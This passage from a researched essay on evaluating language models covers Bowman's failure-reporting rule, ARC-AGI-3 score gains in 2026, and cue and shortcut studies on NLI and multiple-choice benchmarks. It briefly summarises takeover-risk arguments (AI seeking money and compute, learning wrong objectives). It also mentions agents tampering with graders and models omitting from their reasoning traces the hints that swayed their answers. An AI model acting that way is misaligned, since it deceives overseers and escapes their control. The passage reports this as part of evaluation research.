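He also summarizes arguments that highly capable AI could be catastrophic, a possibility language researchers rarely discussed at the time. The first organizations to build it might become too powerful to hold to account. A system might learn a slightly wrong objective, or seek money and computing power because these help with almost any goal. And since people can't directly see why a neural network behaves as it does, they might not notice the danger before they use the system.

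Bowman does not call any of these arguments conclusive, but he argues that researchers need credibility whether or not the arguments are right. If they are right, the field should move effort from making models larger to understanding and controlling them. If they are wrong, language researchers are well placed to explain why, but people who worry about AI risk will not listen to critics who keep describing models from three years earlier.

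### A rule for reporting failures

Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. He bases this on the "Bender Rule", named after Emily Bender, which asks researchers to name the language they study.

The rule applies only to failures. Bowman's reason is that developers try to preserve a model's successes in the next model and remove its failures, so reports of failure go out of date sooner. That is usually true of scores. But if a high score came from a shortcut, the next model may get the same score by using the same shortcut, so a report of success should also explain what the researchers did to rule out shortcuts.

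Bowman also wants reviewers to demand as much evidence for negative claims as for positive ones, and he calls for software that makes it easy to rerun an old analysis on a new model. Better benchmarks would help too, he writes, because it is rational for researchers to doubt an impressive score after seeing many others turn out to mean little. He recommends more work on forecasting from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, so that researchers can prepare tests for abilities before they appear.

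### Systems that did not work at all

Bowman agrees that hype is harmful, and gives as an example a 2018 claim that a system had matched human translators. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, use the same example, but their main concern is with products already in use that did not do what their makers promised. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud, and one of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. From a database of over 800 reported incidents, they selected 283 between 2012 and 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

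| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Impossible task | Predicting from a person's face whether they are a criminal |
| Engineering | An Idaho formula for limiting disability assistance, based on data so poor that its makers had to discard two thirds of the records |
| After release | A language model in Google's search that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of what not to do |
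| Communication | ScaleFactor, a company that advertised accounting software while human accountants did most of the work |

Raji and colleagues complain that critics, as well as salespeople, assume that AI works. They borrow Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the exaggerations it attacks. Vinsel's example is disinformation researchers who repeat companies' claims about how strongly recommendation systems can influence shoppers and voters. Like Raji and colleagues, Bowman accuses critics of failing to check what systems can do, but he thinks they understate it rather than exaggerate it.

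They disagree more about how to reduce present harms. Bowman assumes that the company or agency using a system can see whether it works. Raji and colleagues collected cases that give reasons to doubt this. New York's transit authority, for example, went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. When errors harm benefit claimants or suspects, the organization using the system may not notice or may have little reason to care. Showing that a product fails also has the practical advantage that nobody has to weigh its harms against its benefits. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive.

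Most of these cases are weak evidence about the best language models, since many of the systems were simple formulas or face recognition programs. Bowman's rule would not have helped the people whom MIDAS accused, because they needed to know about that program, not the state of the art. But Raji and colleagues also used the poor record of existing products to dismiss the fear that people might lose control of a very intelligent system as "extremely premature". For that question, the state of the art and its rate of change matter much more than the average product, and both have changed a lot since 2022.

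### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from 2026, shows how quickly an accurate report of failure can go out of date. It consists of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people could solve every game, meaning that at least two of ten members of the public finished each one. The best AI model of March 2026 scored 0.5%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

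The score depends on efficiency. If a fairly good human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. The foundation stops a model after about five times as many actions as the person took, so any level it finishes earns at least about 4%. With a total of 0.5%, the best model finished at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted so that later levels count for more. The models really did fail, even allowing for the strict scoring.

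Scores then rose quickly. The July figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the September one from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November one from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
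| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The March report followed Bowman's rule well. It named the models, which were among the best available. The foundation's stated criteria for choosing games concerned human players and random play, not one model's mistakes. The report also gave a date, which mattered because anyone who repeated the result in November as a fact about frontier models would have been wrong by almost 80 points. If analyses still took the two or three years that Bowman found in 2021, analyses of the March models would appear in 2028 or 2029.

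The setup caused some of the failures. OpenAI noticed in July that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol still had access to its recent moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize responded, according to The Decoder, that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use one setup to rank models, but a low score on it doesn't show what a model can do when its reasoning is kept, as it is in ordinary use. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning.

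A failure that comes from the training data can last much longer. Even a far more capable model can show it if trained on the same data, as LLaMA 3.1 8B's errors on HANS suggest. Knowing the cause of a failure therefore helps predict how long it will last.

The high scores are harder to interpret. In March the foundation wrote that language models "remain bound to task-specific training". By September GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Either newer models no longer had that limit, or their training had included enough similar games. The foundation suspected something like the second explanation for its two earlier tests, which use grids of numbers that stand for colours. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number although the prompt had not explained the code, so its training data probably included such puzzles.

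For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes this kind of practice less useful, though it may still help. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. If a system built for a contest can score that high, a high score alone doesn't establish general ability.

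ARC Prize argues in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the games require the same abilities as real tasks, such as planning and adapting to something new. That is a reason to expect the scores to predict performance elsewhere, but only a comparison with real tasks can confirm that they do. Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

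The same doubt applies to the low scores. GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% on the standard setup in July, after it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Someone who took that score as a measure of its general reasoning would have badly underestimated it.

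## The old datasets given to large language models

In 2021 Bowman asked researchers to rerun old analyses on new models before citing old failures. By 2026 several groups had done this for NLI. Large language models score far higher than BERT did on HANS and Adversarial NLI (ANLI), and they can handle new items that contain none of the best-known cues. But they keep much of their accuracy on MultiNLI when every noun is removed, so cues in that dataset probably still help them.

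### HANS and Adversarial NLI

By 2024, the companies that released large language models had mostly stopped reporting NLI scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on five NLI datasets. Base models are pre-trained but not trained to follow instructions. The models did poorly on most of the datasets without worked examples in the prompt. Adding one example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at around ten. The best model did not get above 70% on development items from the third round of ANLI. RoBERTa had scored 44.4% on that round's test items in 2019.

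Many of the answers still marked wrong on MultiNLI may be reasonable. Madaan and colleagues read 40 items that the largest Llama model had got wrong and found all of them open to interpretation. In one, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's," and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The dataset's label is neutral, but the model answered entailment, as did 66 of 100 people.

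*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on HANS with an instruction and no examples. The model scored 82%, while BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI averaged 52% over ten runs. GPT-4o did better than the crowd workers McCoy and colleagues tested in 2019, who averaged 76%, but worse than the linguists, who averaged 97%.

GPT-4o may still have relied partly on word overlap. When Min and colleagues added a formal description of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The descriptions made small differences between sentences more noticeable, and GPT-4o answered "entailment" less often. Giving that answer less often raises the HANS score only if the model had been giving it too often.

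Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested whether training on model-written data makes fine-tuned models rely more on word overlap. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to write items in the style of MultiNLI and generated 1.8 million. Among items whose hypothesis words all occurred in the premise, 92% of the new ones were labelled entailment, compared with 90% of the original ones. Training a classifier on a random sample of the new items did not consistently lower its accuracy on HANS. But when they trained it only on entailed items with complete overlap and non-entailed items without it, its accuracy on non-entailed overlap items in HANS fell towards zero.

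*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports the newest ANLI scores, for eight large language models. Averaged over the three rounds, Grok 4.7 scored 77.9%, Qwen3.8-27B 75.2% and GPT-4o 71.4%. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on ANLI, scored 56.1%, but ANLI's writers had chosen items that earlier RoBERTa models got wrong, which exaggerates the gap. Differences of a few points mean little because scores depend on the prompt. GPT-4o scored 81.5% on MultiNLI in this study, almost ten points less than Min and colleagues had found.

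### The argument task

Results on the argument task are less informative. Niven and Kao had recommended their mirrored version for later studies, but Ajjour and colleagues gave large language models the original items, including the reason for each claim. They report an average over five very different reasoning tasks, including sorting fallacies into 13 types, so the average doesn't show how well a model chose warrants. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.47 when told to think step by step.

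### MultiNLI without its nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used MultiNLI and ANLI mainly to test models on damaged sentences. A program tagged each word's part of speech and deleted every word of one class. Without nouns, the caption about the woman on the loading dock would become roughly "A selling talking to two on a", and the false hypothesis about her would become "A is not taking for any of her". A reader can no longer tell what the sentences are about, but "not" remains. Talman and others had shown in 2021 that BERT kept most of its MultiNLI accuracy on such sentences, although people found many of them difficult or impossible to judge.

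Some models start from higher scores than others, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate how much of its above-chance performance each one retains:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here *s*<sub>clean</sub> is the score on intact items, *s*<sub>pert</sub> is the score on damaged ones and *c* is the score for guessing. RoBERTa fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 87.8% on intact items and 72.8% without nouns. With three labels, *c* is 33.3%, so

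$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{72.8 - 33.3}{87.8 - 33.3} = 100 \cdot \frac{39.5}{54.5} \approx 72$$

Deleting words also made some models give the same answer to almost every item. When nouns were deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer to 87% of the MultiNLI items. For models whose scores for each possible answer were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score over all items from its score on each item. They then chose the answer whose score was highest relative to its average. This correction raises DeepSeek-V4-Pro's *R* on MultiNLI from 22 to 49.

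| Model | MultiNLI, intact | *R* on MultiNLI without nouns | ANLI, intact | *R* on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
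| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

With nouns removed, the models that answer directly, including RoBERTa, kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. OLMo 3 32B got about 72% of the MultiNLI items right but only about 39% of the ANLI items. The smaller OLMo model kept almost as much of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI as the larger one. Giving the OLMo models five worked examples without nouns helped no more than giving them five intact ones, whereas training RoBERTa on noun-free sentences raised its accuracy on them from 72.8% to 77.7%.

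The contrast between the datasets does not by itself show that cues are responsible. ANLI's writers often asked about details of a passage, so its items may depend more on particular words. For example, with numbers deleted, the four open models kept 96% to 98% of their performance on MultiNLI but 65% to 71% on ANLI, presumably because many ANLI items concern quantities and dates.

Grok 4.7 was the only model that reasoned before answering, and it kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. This result comes from one model on 400 items per dataset, without the correction for favoured answers. But the strongest models of late 2026 also reason before answering, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested none of them, so the contrast may not apply to those models.

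### Memorized items or cues

Models might also cope with missing nouns because the benchmark was in their pre-training data and they recognize the damaged items. To look for signs of this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. At first Qwen was right surprisingly often, but mostly because the word also appeared in the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, Qwen did about as well on ANLI as on MultiNLI.

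They also searched the public pre-training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo models they tested, for runs of 13 words from the items. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round, many of which come from Wikipedia, but only 21% of those in MultiNLI. Performance held up worse on ANLI than on MultiNLI, the opposite of what we would expect if having seen the text protected a model.

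Within each dataset, items whose premise appeared in the pre-training data lost about as much accuracy as the other items. Of 80 such comparisons, 7 had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and those 7 differences were not all in the same direction. The search would have missed reworded copies, and the other models' training data is not public.

To test for cues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a hypothesis-only classifier on MultiNLI, as Gururangan and colleagues had in 2018, and it scored 54.3%. If cues in the hypothesis help a model label sentences with words removed, the model's accuracy should fall less on the items this classifier got right, as long as the cue words remain. Many of the cues are function words such as "not" and "no", which remain when the program deletes nouns but disappear when it keeps only nouns and verbs.

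The two OLMo models and Qwen3.8-27B behaved as this explanation predicts. Without nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the items the classifier had got right than on the others, while Qwen lost only 2.0 points less. With the whole premise missing, OLMo 3 32B lost 18.1 points less. When only nouns and verbs remained, all three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the items the classifier had got right.

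The models that companies host on their own servers did not show this pattern on MultiNLI. When the nouns were missing, GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on the items the classifier had got right. These models may have memorized parts of MultiNLI, since nobody outside the companies knows what they were trained on. They may also use cues that the classifier cannot detect, such as word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

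### Items written after September 2026

To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items, most of them from sentences in Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each sentence. In one style, the models received the same instructions as MultiNLI's writers, along with examples from its training data. In the other, the instructions forbade the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

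Fourteen volunteers then labelled the items without seeing the intended labels, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis dropped every item where someone disagreed with the intended label or reported a problem. This left 168 items in MultiNLI's style and 148 cue-free ones. Each of the other 52 items pairs a sentence from the first version of a new Wikipedia article with one from its current version.

The two styles differed as intended. Negation words appeared in 39% of the contradictions in MultiNLI's style and in none of the cue-free ones. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on the items in MultiNLI's style and 41.9% on the cue-free ones.

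| Model | Cue-free items, intact | *R* without nouns: MultiNLI style | *R* without nouns: cue-free | *R* with only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI style | *R* with only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0% | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6% | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3% | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0% | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
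| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6% | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2% | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9% | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the items in MultiNLI's style, which they cannot have memorized. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be, because the models all answered the same few hundred items.

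The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, which suggests another explanation. If they contain more nouns and verbs, performance on them might fall more when the nouns are removed and less when everything else is removed, even if no model used cues. Comparing only the items in MultiNLI's style partly avoids this problem. Without nouns, the models lost 11 to 28 points less on items that the hypothesis-only classifier could label than on the rest. The confidence interval for this difference excluded zero for seven of the eight models. The hosted models showed the difference too, so they can use such cues, even though there was little evidence that they did so on MultiNLI itself.

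The models scored 93% to 98% on intact items without cues, where guessing would score 33%, so the Clever Hans comparison does not fit them. They can work out the answer without cues, but they can also use cues in the hypothesis when the rest of the sentence is missing. A high score on MultiNLI could come from either method.

The items were easy, though. Volunteers took a median of 21 seconds for each, and disputed items were removed. Most of the remaining items have a label from only one volunteer, and no volunteer was a native English speaker. The instructions for the cue-free items targeted only cues in the hypothesis, so word overlap with the premise may still have helped.

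Models can also do well on damaged items because they already know the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found evidence of this in 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test that supplies a passage of evidence for each question. Without the passages, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier that used only the words of the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models probably relied on biomedical facts learned in training rather than on cues in the questions. Although this knowledge is real, a test of how well a model reads evidence should not reward it.

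### Word overlap inside the models

Word overlap also affects how models represent sentences internally. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises it layer by layer. Averaging the vectors of a sentence gives a summary that search software can use to find texts with similar meanings. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested such summaries on groups of three sentences: an original *a*, a paraphrase *p*, and a distractor *d* that shares many words with the original but means something else. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

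$$\text{dist}(a, p) < \min\{\text{dist}(a, d),\ \text{dist}(p, d)\}$$

Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often failed in the middle layers. They did better in later layers but still made errors in the final ones. Rizwan and colleagues also tested two models trained specifically to compare meanings. These made almost no errors when the distractor named a different person or thing, but had much more trouble when only a property or a relation changed, such as a colour or who did what to whom. HANS tests the same distinction with its subject-object swaps.

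This is only weak evidence about a model's answers, because a model does not have to compare averaged vectors to answer a question. It matters more for software that relies on the vectors, such as BERTScore, an automatic measure of summary quality that uses them to compare texts. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write texts that matched the wording but did not summarize the document. BERTScore rated these at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model assigns to a text, did so in 20%.

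### Sentence patterns and subject areas

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a shortcut based on grammar. They suspected that models link a particular sequence of parts of speech with one subject area. In their main example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with a similar sequence.

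Researchers fine-tuned three OLMo 2 models on 21,606 statements about pairs such as Paris and France, using a different sentence pattern for each subject area. The models correctly completed 92% to 94% of the pairs in the pattern they had learned for that area, but only 40% to 51% in a pattern from another area, although the statement meant much the same. They still completed 90% to 93% of the pairs when antonyms replaced key words in the familiar pattern.

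With random words in the familiar pattern, however, the models completed only 13% to 24%, so the pattern alone was not enough, and the nonsense question about Paris is not a typical result. Shaib and colleagues had built the link between pattern and subject into the training data, so the experiment shows that a model can learn this shortcut, but not how often ordinary training teaches it.

Shaib and colleagues tested already trained models on tasks from a public collection of instructions that OLMo 2 had trained on. One task was a version of SNLI with explanations. When synonyms replaced some words in the instructions, OLMo 2 7B scored 61% with patterns they counted as familiar and 46% with other patterns. GPT-4o scored 44% and 21%.

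Part of this drop comes from how Shaib and colleagues sorted the patterns. They counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A model that fails on a prompt will often fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever the reason for the first failure. GPT-4o scored 89% when antonyms replaced the words in familiar patterns, twice its score with synonyms. Neither a grammatical shortcut nor real understanding would predict this. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm that the model was trained on the same collection. They did not test models that reason before answering.

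## Multiple-choice and image tests answered with part of the question missing

Many benchmarks for large language models use multiple-choice questions because a program can score them easily. Researchers can adapt the hypothesis-only baseline to these benchmarks by showing a model the answer options without the question. Models often score far above chance on this test. In 2018 such a result would have pointed to cues in the wording, but newer models can infer some answers using information learned in training, so the score is harder to interpret.

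### Answering from the options alone

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, mostly at college level) and SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects). Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without writing out its reasoning first. When the researchers left out the question, they told the model so in the prompt and instructed it to use "any strategy necessary".

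All twelve models beat guessing. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%. These are the choices-only scores of six of the others:

| Model | ARC, direct answer | ARC, after reasoning | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
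| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

Reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw only the answer choices, and in 25 when they also saw the question. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its choices-only score slightly.

On ARC and MMLU, the models scored much higher with the question than without it, so the options alone cannot explain their scores on the full test. But on SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well without the question as with it when they answered directly, so their scores on the full test may have come largely from the options. The gap between their scores with and without the question widened when they reasoned before answering.

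### What the models wrote while guessing

Balepur and colleagues then read 180 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, from three models working on ARC without the questions. In some traces, the models relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 from a list of numbers because it was the "messiest". In others, they used knowledge to identify an option as a true fact, reject a food chain in which spiders eat grass, or look for what the options had in common.

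In many traces, the models also guessed the missing question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model guessed that the question was probably "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" and chose trees. On ARC, the guessed question meant the same as the original in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of cases where it answered wrongly. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. The odds of a right answer on ARC were about half as high when the trace mentioned a shallow cue, but no strategy clearly predicted whether an answer on MMLU was right.

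Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question is not always a flaw, since a model that reconstructs a question and answers it has used the knowledge the item was meant to test. But the contrast between 83% and 9% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it would also appear if the model chose an answer first and then made up a question to fit. Suppose a model picks trees because they are the odd one out. Almost any question with that answer would be about renewable resources, so the model's question would match the original. If the model had picked aluminium, it would have made up a question about metals, which would not match.

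Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, partly avoided this problem by asking models only to reconstruct the question. They showed twelve models the options from 2,576 medical exam items and had another model judge whether each reconstructed question matched the original. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, succeeded on 26.8% of the items and the weakest on 9.3%. Many of these questions describe a particular patient, so they are harder to guess than ARC's.

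The models may also have memorized some of the questions, since the exams are widely available online. Nananukul and Kejriwal were looking for memorization, but they say that their test cannot separate it from inference. Neither memorization nor inference can account for most of the models' ordinary scores. Items that a model answered correctly but could not reconstruct made up 56% to 71% of the total, compared with 7% to 25% for items it both reconstructed and answered correctly.

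### Whether guessing the question is a shortcut

Guessing the question from the answer options fits the definition of a shortcut. If an examiner kept the four options but asked which one is a metal, a model that used only the options would still answer "trees".

However, when Balepur and colleagues read traces for the same items with the question included, none contained a guess at what the question was. Shallow cues did appear, but usually as a check after the model had solved the problem. As Srikanth and Rudinger found for NLI, success on part of the input doesn't show that a model ignores the rest. Changing the question while keeping the options would directly test whether a model ignores the question.

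Balepur and colleagues tried the opposite change on one item, which asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. Guides to writing exams already advise making all the options the same kind. A single item proves little about the benchmark, but it shows how a trace can help a test writer find and repair a weak question.

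### How far to trust the traces

All of this depends on the traces describing how the models chose their answers, which Balepur and colleagues checked in three ways. The models usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could identify from a trace which option the model had picked. When the researchers planted an obvious cue, such as listing the same option twice, the traces mentioned it.

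A made-up justification could pass the first two checks. If a model gives the same answer without writing a trace, the trace may not have produced that answer, and a good made-up justification also makes clear which option it defends. The third check is better, but a duplicated option is easy to notice, and a model might report it without mentioning a slight preference for longer answers. Balepur and colleagues call the traces soft evidence, which seems right.

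Other experiments show how often models fail to mention what influenced their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark favouring one answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Twelve open-weight reasoning models acknowledged the influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. An earlier study found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If models omit the influence of cues in the options as often, the count of shallow strategies on ARC is too low.

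Even a faithful trace can mislead readers about which of its steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small Qwen models from successive points in their solutions to maths problems, 50 times at each point, to see how often they reached the same final answer. In one solution, two nearly identical sentences announced a check for mistakes. The first didn't change the chance of reaching that answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read only the text were far from reliable at identifying the steps that mattered. Counting how many traces mention a strategy therefore doesn't show how many answers depended on it.

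### Reasoning before and after seeing the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, take a stricter view and count any advantage a model gets from the options as exploitation, even if it involves skill. The rules of the test allow such exploitation, unlike the tampering with graders that researchers have seen in some AI agents. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and compared each model's performance with and without the options.

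A model that knows the answer to a share *A*<sub>FT</sub> of the questions when it has to write its own answer, and guesses among *k* options on the rest, should score *A*<sub>FT</sub> + (1 − *A*<sub>FT</sub>)/*k* on the multiple-choice version. Exploitation is the amount by which its real multiple-choice score, *A*<sub>MC</sub>, exceeds that:

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

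If a model answers 60% of questions correctly in its own words and 90% when given four options, guessing on the other 40% would raise its score only to about 70%. *E* is the remaining 20 points.

When shown the answer options, almost every model scored higher than knowledge plus guessing would predict, and reasoning models generally exceeded that prediction by the most. Raman and colleagues report that models above about 50 billion parameters gained 30 to 40 points from seeing the options before they reasoned. OpenAI's o3 gained less because it answered 77% of the questions correctly without them.

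The researchers also varied when the options appeared. In one version, a model saw only the question, reasoned about it, and then had to pick a letter without further reasoning once it saw the options. Scores from this version were a good guide to how well the models answered in their own words. When models could see the options while reasoning, they scored well above what they achieved in their own words. Most reasoning models cannot answer without reasoning again, so the only ones that could take the first version were the Qwen3 models, which let users switch reasoning off.

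Models can use the options by trying each one in an equation, or by noticing that their own result is missing and looking for the mistake. They can also choose the option closest to their own answer, but this mattered less, explaining about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. In another version, "No other option is correct" sometimes replaced the right answer, and most models scored 2 to 15 points lower.

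Harder wrong options only partly fixed the problem. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while MMLU has four. Yet when models saw only the options, reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than other models did on MMLU, after scores were corrected for the number of options.

Some of the gap may come from grading, because the program that compared the models' own answers with the correct ones could reject a right answer in an unexpected form. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a language model to grade answers instead, and average accuracy on their medical questions still fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. But some exam questions, such as "Which of the following is true?", make little sense without their options. Raman and colleagues removed such questions.

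Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the score is for. A pupil who eliminates three wrong answers has shown some knowledge, and so has a model that does the same. But people seldom give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from. Raman and colleagues cite a 2023 study of real conversations in which only about 7% of requests included one. A multiple-choice score therefore overestimates how often a model will be right in ordinary use, even if the model used the answer options intelligently.

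### How common flawed questions are

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve benchmarks for three kinds of flaw. A question counted as contaminated if it appeared online. It had a shortcut if models could pick the right option without seeing the question and, when they then guessed the question, their guess did not match the original. The third check was against 19 rules educators have developed for writing exams, such as having only one correct answer and making the wrong answers plausible.

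They found flaws in every benchmark. About 47% of TruthfulQA's questions were online. Every question in HellaSwag, a test of common sense with machine-written wrong answers, broke at least two of the writing rules. Questions from real student exams had far fewer writing errors but were more often online, partly because students share them as study aids.

To see what the flaws do to scores, they tested ten models on flawed and unflawed questions:

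| Flaw | Accuracy on questions with the flaw | Accuracy on the others | Effect of removing flawed questions on the models' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears online | 78% | 76% | none |
| Shortcut | 73% | 77% | none |
| Two or more writing errors | 75% | 84% | up to two places |

Bad writing had the largest effect, lowering scores. Without the badly written questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth.

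Surprisingly, shortcuts did not make questions easier, perhaps because the check also flags questions that models guessed correctly by luck. BenchMarker relied on a majority of three models, and if three models guess independently among four options, at least two are right about 16% of the time. Luck alone could therefore produce the 12% shortcut rate it reported for MMLU. The judges were also imperfect. The best one agreed with human annotators on 82% of the shortcut labels and 71% of the contamination labels.

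Repairs to old benchmarks sometimes added new errors. The extra wrong answers that a language model wrote for MMLU-Pro made the test harder, but Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues estimate that the share of questions in which an option marked wrong is correct rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how much an element's atomic number changes. The right answer is "zero", but the new wrong options include "does not change".

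### Image tests without the images

Questions about pictures offer a cleaner test, because a model cannot use visual understanding to answer them when the pictures are missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six image and video benchmarks with the pictures removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures.

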